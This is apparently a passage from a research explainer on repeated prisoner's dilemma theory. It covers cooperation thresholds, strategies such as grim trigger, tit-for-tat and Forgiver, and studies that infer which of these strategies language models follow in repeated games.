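A player that defects in the first round gets T once. After that the other player defects for ever, and the best reply is to defect too, which earns P in every later round. The expected total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

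δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. For the delivery firms, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| δ | Always cooperate | Defect from the first round | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | Cooperate |

A player faces the same expected future in round 7 as in round 1, so if defecting first does not raise its expected payoff now, it will not do so later. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because a player that expects its opponent to defect forever can do no better than to defect as well. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at or above the threshold.

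No strategy can sustain steady cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger can, because none punishes a defection more harshly, as Vespa, Weidman and Wilson point out in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021). The formula therefore gives a minimum continuation probability. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for example, uses grim trigger for simplicity to calculate the threshold for the prisoner's dilemma, but the strategy in the experiment's code punishes for only a limited time. Such a milder strategy may need a higher δ than the formula gives.

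### The threshold for tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat forgives, which gives its opponent another way to cheat. A player can defect once, accept the retaliation in the next round while cooperating, and then return to mutual cooperation. It gets T followed by S in those two rounds, instead of R twice. Everything afterwards is the same, so cheating in this way does not pay if

R + δR ≥ T + δS,

which rearranges to

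δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the delivery payoffs, this threshold is 2/3. At a δ of 0.6, cooperating in both rounds is worth 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 points, while defecting and then accepting the retaliation is worth 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 5. A grim-trigger player would have deterred the same opponent, because grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection.

A player could also defect against tit-for-tat for ever, getting T once and P from then on, as it would against grim trigger. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium only if δ meets the conditions for both a single defection and permanent defection. For the delivery firms, the condition for a single defection is stricter, at 2/3. In Akata and colleagues' game, the condition for permanent defection is stricter, at 0.4 compared with 0.25 for a single defection.

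Even then, tit-for-tat is not generally subgame perfect. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. Under tit-for-tat, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. If the other cooperated instead, both would earn R in every round again. Forgiving is better for the injured player when R + δR > T + δS, which is almost the same inequality as before. So whenever δ is high enough that the threat of retaliation makes a single defection strictly unprofitable, the injured player would do better not to retaliate.

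### Many equilibria

These calculations are special cases of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result for years before anyone published it. If the players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than P on average can be an equilibrium. The players follow the pattern, and if either departs from it, both defect from then on.

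The pattern need not be fair. One firm could always send fresh reports while the other sent a stale one every fourth day. The first would average 2.25 points a day and the second 3.5. Both would do better than the 1 point a day each would get from mutual defection, so with a high enough δ, the threat of a complete breakdown of cooperation can sustain even this arrangement.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for all the games in their benchmark. If some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the single round, repetition with a high enough δ can sustain that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also prove the corresponding result for Nash equilibrium when players see only the last few rounds, as the models did in their prompts.

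Always defecting is still an equilibrium at every δ, even 0.99, because a player whose opponent will defect whatever happens can only lose by cooperating. Theory therefore permits cooperation above the threshold but does not predict it. A model that defects in every round of a game with δ at 0.8 has not necessarily made a mistake, since it may have expected its opponent to do the same.

Economists have long been uncomfortable with how many equilibria repeated games can have. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". A common remedy is to assume that players will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them, but in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, people often failed to do so. To predict what players will do, a theory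 has to account for what they expect from each other.

### What a player must believe about its partner

A simple way to do this is to reduce the choice to two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. The table gives a player's expected total for each combination, using the delivery payoffs and a δ of 0.8.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 15 | 4 |
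| **Always defect** | 9 | 5 |

If the partner plays grim trigger, a player scores 6 points more by doing the same than by always defecting. If the partner always defects, grim trigger scores 1 point less, because the player cooperates in the first round before it sees the partner defect. The four payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, so repetition has turned a game in which defection is always the better choice into one in which the better choice depends on whether a player trusts its partner to cooperate.

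Let *p* be the probability that a player assigns to its partner playing grim trigger. Grim trigger is the better choice if 6*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/7 (about 0.14). The player does not need much confidence that its partner will play grim trigger, because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain.

The general formula comes from the same comparison. Multiplying each expected total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round:

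- both play grim trigger: R
- grim trigger against always defect: (1 − δ)S + δP
- always defect against grim trigger: (1 − δ)T + δP
- both always defect: P

Grim trigger is better against a grim-trigger partner by R − (1 − δ)T − δP, and worse against a constant defector by (1 − δ)(P − S). A player is indifferent when *p* times the first amount equals 1 − *p* times the second. Solving for *p* gives the critical belief:

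*p*\* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(1 − δ)(P − S) + R − (1 − δ)T − δP].

At δ = 0.8, the delivery payoffs give *p*\* = 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14, as before. At δ = 0.6, *p*\* rises to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the grim-trigger threshold, *p*\* reaches 1, so a player does better by defecting unless it is certain of its partner, and even then it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

All four totals stay the same if tit-for-tat replaces grim trigger, because the two strategies play identically against each other and against a constant defector. The belief *p* can therefore cover both kinds of partner. But the calculation leaves out every other strategy, such as defecting once, which tit-for-tat would forgive.

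A player that knows nothing about its partner might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Grim trigger is risk dominant if it is the better choice for such a player, that is, if *p*\* is below 0.5. Setting *p*\* to 0.5 in the formula and solving for δ gives the point at which this begins:

δ = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

For the delivery firms, this is 3/5, or 0.6. When the chance of another round is between 0.5 and 0.6, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, but a player that thought its partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect would do better to defect.

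The sucker's payoff, S, appears here although it was absent from the grim-trigger threshold. Andres (2023) explains in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player certain of its partner's cooperation can ignore S, but a player with any doubt has to consider how much it would lose by being exploited. The difference matters when comparing payoffs, as the next table does for four games. One is from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which people play against GPT-5.2 with δ at 0.8. Akata and colleagues' game had a known last round, so its figures show what would apply to their payoffs if the ending were random.

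| Game | T, R, P, S | Grim-trigger threshold | Threshold for a single defection against tit-for-tat | Risk dominance begins | *p*\* at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery firms | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Akata and colleagues | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 37, 30, 17, 0 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

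Akata and colleagues' payoffs have a lower threshold for grim trigger than the delivery firms' payoffs, but a higher one for risk dominance. Cheating a cooperator gains 2 points in both games. Compared with mutual cooperation, each later round of mutual defection loses a player 3 points in Akata and colleagues' game and 2 in the delivery firms'. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain with a trusted partner in Akata and colleagues' game, but it is harder to start with an unknown one because a player that cooperates alone gives up 5 points. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, to score as many points as possible, a model should try grim trigger rather than constant defection if it estimates more than a one-in-four chance that the other player will cooperate conditionally.

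Risk dominance is a rule of thumb for choosing between equilibria. The theory doesn't require players to follow it, but it fits human behaviour better than the grim-trigger threshold alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from their survey that people cooperate at high rates only when cooperation is worthwhile despite considerable doubt that the partner will cooperate. To test whether beliefs about the partner affect cooperation, Vespa and colleagues let people exchange messages before playing a game in which cooperation had almost always collapsed. Most then cooperated throughout, although the payoffs and δ had not changed.

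### What mistakes do

The calculations so far assume that players carry out the moves they intend. Suppose each player has a 1% chance in every round of making the opposite move by accident, and that its partner cannot tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

Under grim trigger, the first slip ends cooperation for good. Two such players will last about 50 rounds on average before one of them slips. This hardly matters in short games. With δ at 0.8, a slip occurs in only about 9% of games, but with δ at 0.99 it occurs in about two-thirds. Grim trigger is therefore most likely to end cooperation by accident in long games, where cooperation is most attractive in theory.

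Tit-for-tat does not collapse completely, but it passes the mistake back and forth. In this example, A slips in round 2.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 2 | Defect (slip) | Cooperate |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect |

The players keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the other player defects by mistake, they both defect until the next mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a very long game they spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each averages (R + P + S + T)/4 per round. With the delivery payoffs, that is 2.25 points instead of 3. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but do not change this long-run average.

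A strategy that sometimes forgives a defection can break a cycle of retaliation, and if mistakes are rare it earns almost as much as steady cooperation. But forgiveness stops helping when mistakes are so common that the other player's moves are close to random. Those moves then hardly depend on what the first player did, so always defecting is the best reply.

Language models can produce something like a slip without a reasoning error. If the harness drew each move from percentages the model gave, as in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, a model that put 95% on cooperating would defect in one round out of twenty on average. A partner that saw only the moves could not distinguish these defections from deliberate ones. If two models did this while otherwise playing grim trigger, their cooperation would last about ten rounds on average.

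## Reading a strategy from a model's choices

Researchers usually summarise a model's moves by its cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative. But this rate depends on the opponent. When Akata and colleagues matched GPT-4 with a copy of itself, it cooperated in all ten rounds. Against a program that always defects, it cooperated in only one. To predict what GPT-4 would do with a partner that defects once and then cooperates, an experimenter needs to know the strategy behind its moves, because neither figure is enough.

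### Memory-1 strategies

A memory-1 strategy depends only on the last round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the last round (CC, CD, DC and DD). Each label gives the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
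|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | *q* | 1 | *q* |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger fits in this table because, barring mistakes, CC never recurs once either player has defected. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with a small probability *q*, which lets it escape a cycle of retaliation.

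A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that.

Forgiver defects once after being exploited and cooperates in every other case. It differs from tit-for-tat only after mutual defection, when tit-for-tat defects again. Two Forgivers therefore take turns defecting after one accidental defection, but return to cooperating if they ever defect together.

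The next table gives the cooperation rate of each strategy over ten rounds against three simple opponents. The value of *q* is 10%.

| Strategy | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects in round 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 100% | 19% | 91% |
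| Grim trigger | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Forgiver | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Six of the seven strategies have the same rate with a partner that always cooperates. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger also tie against an opponent that always defects, and tit-for-tat and Forgiver tie against the opponent that defects once. The last two columns together separate all seven.

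Akata and colleagues used all three of these opponents. GPT-4's cooperation rates were 100%, 10% and 10%, and only grim trigger matches them. GPT-4 defected in all nine rounds after the single defection, even though the other player cooperated in each of them.

Akata and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 had failed to detect that the other player wanted to cooperate. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it started to cooperate again. In their experiment with people, some participants faced a version of GPT-4 that had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. This version reached mutual cooperation slightly more often than the standard one, but the participants' average score did not change.

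### Asking for a move after every outcome

Models often cooperate with one another so steadily that their matches don't show how they would act after a defection. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play one another in games of "at least 10 rounds", and every model cooperated in every round. A researcher could estimate only two of the five probabilities from these matches, those of cooperating in the first round and after mutual cooperation (CC).

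They therefore asked for the other replies directly. Their prompt described an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, with moves called L and R and the delivery firms' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It included both players' choices from the previous round, and the model had to answer L or R without an explanation. They used a separate prompt for the opening move. Each model answered 50 times in each of the five situations, and the table shows how many answers were cooperative.

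| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

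Claude and GPT-4o would have identical cooperation rates in a match with each other, since neither would ever defect. But after a single accidental defection, GPT-4o would defect for the rest of the game, while Claude would still cooperate every other round.

Some of the strategy names in the last column are only approximate. True generous tit-for-tat cooperates equally often after CD and DD, but Llama cooperated in 26% of its answers after CD and 56% after DD. Gemini cooperated 42% of the time after mutual defection, which puts it slightly closer to grim trigger than to win-stay lose-shift.

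Fifty answers also leave some doubt about a cooperation rate of zero. When a model never cooperated in a given situation, Pal and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7% for its cooperation rate. A player that forgave 7% of defections would eventually restore cooperation in a long game, whereas a grim-trigger player never would.

The counts between 0 and 50 need even more careful interpretation. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5 to make the answers as consistent as possible. A count of 13 out of 50 shows that Llama was close to undecided, but it doesn't reliably show how often Llama would forgive at an ordinary temperature. The prompt's wording also matters, since adding one sentence about the goal turned several models into constant defectors.

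### Partners and rivals

Once an experimenter has all five probabilities, it is possible to calculate how the strategy would do against any opponent, including ones that the model has never met. Pal and colleagues used this to sort the strategies into two classes from the theory of repeated games:

- A partner cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. Two partners are therefore in a Nash equilibrium.
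- A rival never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does.

With the delivery payoffs, grim trigger is a partner when δ is at least 0.5. Always defect is a rival at any δ, because a defecting player never scores less in a round than the other player.

If the game never ends and future points count as much as present ones, all five models' strategies are partners. At a δ of 0.99, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria. None of the five strategies is a rival.

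Gemini's strategy is not a best response to itself because it sometimes opens with a defection. Two copies therefore average 2.96 points per round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. A player that always opens with cooperation but otherwise follows Gemini's strategy scores slightly higher against Gemini than an exact copy would.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, fails because its punishment is too short. Suppose that a constant defector plays against it.

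1. Forgiver cooperates in round 1, and the defector earns T.
2. Forgiver defects in round 2, and both earn P.
3. Forgiver cooperates again in round 3 because the last round was mutual defection, and the defector earns T again.

The defector's payoffs are T, P, T, P and so on. Each pair of rounds is worth T + δP to it, while a pair of cooperative rounds would be worth R + δR. Its average per round, with later rounds discounted, is

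(T + δP)/(1 + δ).

With the delivery payoffs, this is (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), which is more than 3 for every δ below 1. The defector averages 3.67 points per round at a δ of 0.5, 3.22 at 0.8 and 3.01 at 0.99. GPT-5 also cooperated every time after mutual defection, so its strategy has the same weakness. Llama's strategy does not have this weakness, although Llama forgave exploitation more often than any other model. Its strategy cooperates only about half the time after mutual defection, so a constant defector would average about 2.7 points against it.

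Forgiver is an equilibrium when R + δR ≥ T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The right-hand side is the normalised temptation. It equals 1 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a game with those payoffs and any chance of ending cannot meet the condition. For Akata and colleagues' payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, it is 2/3. In that game with δ = 0.8, a constant defector would average 7.78 points per round against Forgiver, less than the 8 it could get by cooperating.

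The payoffs that researchers use most often are therefore exactly on a boundary. Pal and colleagues' calculations fit the formula. In their games with payoffs of 10 + *x*, 10, *x* and 0, at a δ of 0.99, Forgiver is an equilibrium when *x* is 4 or less but not when *x* is between 5 and 9.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how small the failure can be. At a δ of 0.99, a player that always defects against Forgiver would expect to score only about 1 point more over a whole game than the 300 it would expect from cooperating.

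### What a single round leaves out

A model in a real match usually sees more than the last round. Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that described the last two rounds, and some of the replies changed completely.

When the prompt showed one round, Claude always cooperated after exploiting its partner. When the prompt showed two rounds and Claude had exploited its partner in the second, it cooperated only if the partner had exploited it in the first, which made Claude's defection a retaliation. If both players had cooperated in the first round, Claude defected again in all 50 answers. Claude also defected if its partner had exploited it in the first round and both had cooperated in the second.

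When shown only the previous round, GPT-5 never cooperated after CD. When shown two rounds, it cooperated after CD in 46 of 50 answers if it had exploited the partner in the round before. It therefore kept cooperating after the partner retaliated for its defection. A memory-1 strategy cannot express this because it treats every CD alike.

These differences also affect the equilibrium calculation. With two rounds visible, Claude would respond to a constant defector by cooperating once, defecting twice, and repeating the cycle. The defector would earn 5, 1 and 1 points in each cycle, an average of about 2.33 per round if later rounds count fully. Constant defection would no longer earn more than mutual cooperation at any δ above about 0.62. Pal and colleagues therefore classify Claude's two-round strategy as a partner when the chance of the game ending is close to zero. GPT-4o's and GPT-5's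 two-round strategies are partners too, but Gemini's and Llama's are not even equilibria.

Neither version shows what the models would do with a full history. The method also requires a model to continue from moves it might never have made. For example, Claude had to say what it would do if its partner had exploited it and both players had then cooperated, although Claude always defected in the round after being exploited.

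### Fitting known strategies to a record of play

An experimenter can let a model play and look for a known strategy that would have produced similar moves, instead of asking the model about hypothetical histories. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) did this in *Nicer than Humans* with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old.

Each game lasted 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting. They prompted each model to get as many points as possible in the long run and showed it the last ten rounds and the running totals. To check that the models understood the prompt, the researchers also quizzed them about the rules, past moves and scores. For most types of question, the models were right 80% to 100% of the time.

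To identify the strategies, Fontana and colleagues used a statistical method from research on human players. The method calculates what each strategy on a list would have done against the same opponent, then scores each strategy by how likely the model's actual moves would be under it. The list included always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and random play.

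Grim trigger fitted Llama 3's choices best at every setting. Llama 3 cooperated in nearly all rounds with an opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds when the opponent defected even rarely. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents, but were closer to always cooperate when the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was less consistent than Llama 2. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile opponents and did not cooperate fully even with one that never defected.

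Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. But the human results came from earlier experiments in which people played each other and could reward cooperation and punish defection. The models' opponents chose at random, regardless of the models' moves, so defecting in every round earned the most points however often the opponent cooperated. The models may therefore have seemed forgiving because they failed to notice that their opponents' choices were random.

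Random opponents also make some strategies hard to tell apart. If the opponent cooperates 60% of the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates for an average of 2.5 rounds before it sees a defection and defects for the rest of the game. It plays the other 97 or so rounds exactly like a constant defector, so almost all the evidence that separates the two strategies comes from the first few moves of each game.

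The fit can only identify strategies on the list, which included neither Forgiver nor generous tit-for-tat. Fontana and colleagues also measured several separate traits, including how often a model avoided defecting first, how readily it forgave and how promptly it retaliated. Tit-for-tat scores well on all three, but none of the models did so against any of the opponents.

### Comparing replies to cooperation and defection

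A simpler method, which doesn't require a list of strategies, is to calculate from any record of play how often a model cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it cooperated after its partner defected. Affonso (2026) used these two rates in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* to compare 25 models from seven developers. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

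The models played 38 different games at a temperature of 1. The rates come from ten games that Affonso groups as cooperation games. In most of these ten, the models knew there would be ten rounds. The table shows how Affonso sorted the models, with each example's two rates in brackets.

| Type | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Over 60% | Under 10% | 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8%, 4.5%) |
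| Grudge-holder | Over 60% | Under 3% | 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (83.6%, 0.3%) |
| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40% | Less often than after cooperation, but the model misses the limits for a strict reciprocator | 6 | GPT-4o Mini (67.2%, 18.3%) |
| Weak reciprocator | 20% to 40% | Less often than after cooperation | 2 | GPT-5.3 (34.0%, 1.8%) |
| Unconditional defector | Under 20% | Under 10% | 3 | GPT-5 Nano (2.1%, 1.0%) |
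| Anti-reciprocator | Less often than after defection | More often than after cooperation | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B (14.3%, 22.2%) |

Most of the models were much more likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had just defected. Finer distinctions are less certain because the rate after a partner's cooperation combines CC and DC, and the rate after a partner's defection combines CD and DD.

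Affonso compares the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger. But these limits would classify a perfect tit-for-tat player as a grudge-holder, because it would cooperate after 100% of its partner's cooperative moves and 0% of its partner's defections. The two strategies differ after DC, when the player has defected and the partner has cooperated. Tit-for-tat then goes back to cooperating and grim trigger does not, but the merged rates don't show that case separately.

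Conditional cooperation rates also depend on the opponent. If the opponent never defects, a grim-trigger player cooperates 100% of the time after the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on, the same player's rate is 0%.

For some of the larger models, only a few moves separate the two types. Claude Opus 4.6 counts as a strict reciprocator because it cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections, while Gemini 3 Pro counts as a grudge-holder because it cooperated after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5% of defections, which is low enough for a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

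### The spread across 25 models

Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool all ten cooperation games, according to the supplementary material, although Affonso's opening figure labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma.

Only four of the ten games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Three are public goods games, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. The others involve sharing a limited resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. One of the four prisoner's dilemmas has payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, and another has payoffs of 6, 3, 1 and 0. In both, players who take turns defecting score at least as well as players who always cooperate, so a low cooperation rate does not necessarily mean poor play.

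The models also differed in their opponents and number of trials. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, themselves and a set of fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of model, opponent and game. The nine frontier models, which include the four most cooperative, played only the fixed programs, with only one trial per combination.

A model's cooperation rate depends partly on how often its partners cooperate, which affects comparisons between the two groups. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. If Haiku had kept its own two reply rates but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation rate after the opening round would have been about 51% instead of 37%. This estimate is rough because partners cooperate partly in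 response to the model, but it suggests that a sizeable part of the 32-point gap between the two models' overall rates could come from their opponents.

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models and rose across generations of Google models. The next table compares models of the same size class, so the type of opponent is also the same within each row.

| Models | Cooperation rates, oldest model first | Opponents |
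|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | Models and programs |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | Models and programs |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | Programs |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% | Models and programs |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% | Programs |
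| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% | Programs |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% | Programs |

The smaller OpenAI and Google models show large changes that follow the trends Affonso describes, but the bigger models do not follow those trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are less precise because each cell had a single trial, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison. A new version can behave very differently from the one it replaces, and the direction of the change is hard to predict from the developer's earlier models.

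Affonso argues that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. Anthropic's results fit this claim best, since its four frontier models are within 2.5 points of one another. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so the developer is often a poor predictor of an individual model's cooperation. Affonso also compared developers only descriptively, judging that there were too few models from each for a formal test.

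Llama 3.3 70B's results are the clearest reason not to treat any of these measurements as a fixed trait of a model. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it was the most forgiving of the five models and always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and somewhat more often after a defection. The two experiments differed in temperature, in the games they included and in whether the model was told when the game would end. According to Affonso's supplementary material, the letter that stood for cooperation could also change between rounds, so a model that mixed up the letters might seem to reward defection.

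## Whether models respond to the length of the game and the cost of cooperating

A model that cooperates with every cooperative partner may be taking future rounds into account, or it may cooperate whatever the future holds. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the game and seeing whether the model's moves change too. Theory suggests three things to look for:

1. Players should cooperate less as δ, the chance of another round, falls.
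2. They should cooperate less as cooperating costs them more.
3. If they know which round is the last, they should defect in it.

The third prediction is the firmest, because defection strictly dominates in the last round, which is a one-shot game. The other two predictions describe tendencies. When δ is above the grim-trigger threshold, steady cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria, so a model that cooperates equally often at δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 has not made a mistake.

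### How people respond

In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó published an experiment in which people played several games in a row, each with a random ending. Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed the later research and found that people cooperate more when δ, the probability that the game continues after each round, is higher and when mutual cooperation pays more.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, combined earlier laboratory results with new experiments on 240 people. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. A higher R makes cooperation cheaper, since a player gives up only T − R by not exploiting a cooperator. The table gives human cooperation rates over all rounds for two values of R. (Kasberger and colleagues report how far people were ahead of learning algorithms. Adding the algorithms' own rates, which were zero in most of these cases,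 gives the human ones.)

| | R = 32 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 8% | 21% |
| δ = 0.75 | 19% | 60% |
| δ = 0.9 | 36% | About 80% |
| Grim-trigger threshold | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Risk dominance begins | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Both predictions hold, but human cooperation does not rise sharply at the grim-trigger threshold. When R was 32, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 made cooperation an equilibrium, but the cooperation rate rose only from 8% to 19%. When R was 40, people cooperated about 20 percentage points more at a δ of 0.9 than at 0.75, even though each value was above both thresholds.

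These people had practice, since in the new experiments they played up to 15 games and were randomly re-paired after each one, whereas each prompt to a model usually starts with no earlier games.

In games with a known ending, people cooperate less and less as the end approaches. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10% to 20%, citing a 2018 paper by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel among other sources.

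### Telling models the chance of another round

Pal and colleagues repeated their test of single replies, adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the probability that the interaction would end after each round. These probabilities corresponded to δ values of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the payoffs were those of the delivery firms. They also ran a one-shot version (δ = 0), whose prompt said that there would be no further interaction. The table shows how many of 50 opening moves were cooperative.

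| Model | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Gemini is the only model whose opening moves follow the prediction over the full range of δ. Pal and colleagues report two sets of figures for this experiment, which disagree for Gemini and GPT-4o. At a δ of 0.5, Gemini opens with cooperation 10 times in the first set and 23 times in the second, but in both sets its opening cooperation clearly declines as δ falls.

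As δ fell, GPT-5 cooperated less often after exploiting its partner (in 43, 42, 39 and then 9 answers) and after mutual defection (in 50, 49, 50 and then 32). Nearly all of the change came at the lowest δ. GPT-4o's rate of cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear trend in either set of figures.

Claude always followed Forgiver, whatever the value of δ, but it defected in all 50 answers to the one-shot prompt. Its choices therefore depended on whether further rounds were possible, not on how many were likely. Llama's opening moves depended on neither.

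The new sentence did affect Llama's later moves, whatever number it contained. Llama had been the most forgiving of the five models when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", but it switched to grim trigger once the prompt gave a chance of ending, even 1%. Pal and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had reacted more drastically in Akata and colleagues' experiments, where it defected in every round if the prompt mentioned even a very small chance of ending. A researcher who compares a prompt that states δ with one that omits it may therefore be measuring the effect of the sentence rather than the probability.

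### At the threshold

Of the four probabilities, only 0.5 gives models much reason to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is exactly the threshold at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation, so any doubt about the partner makes defection better.

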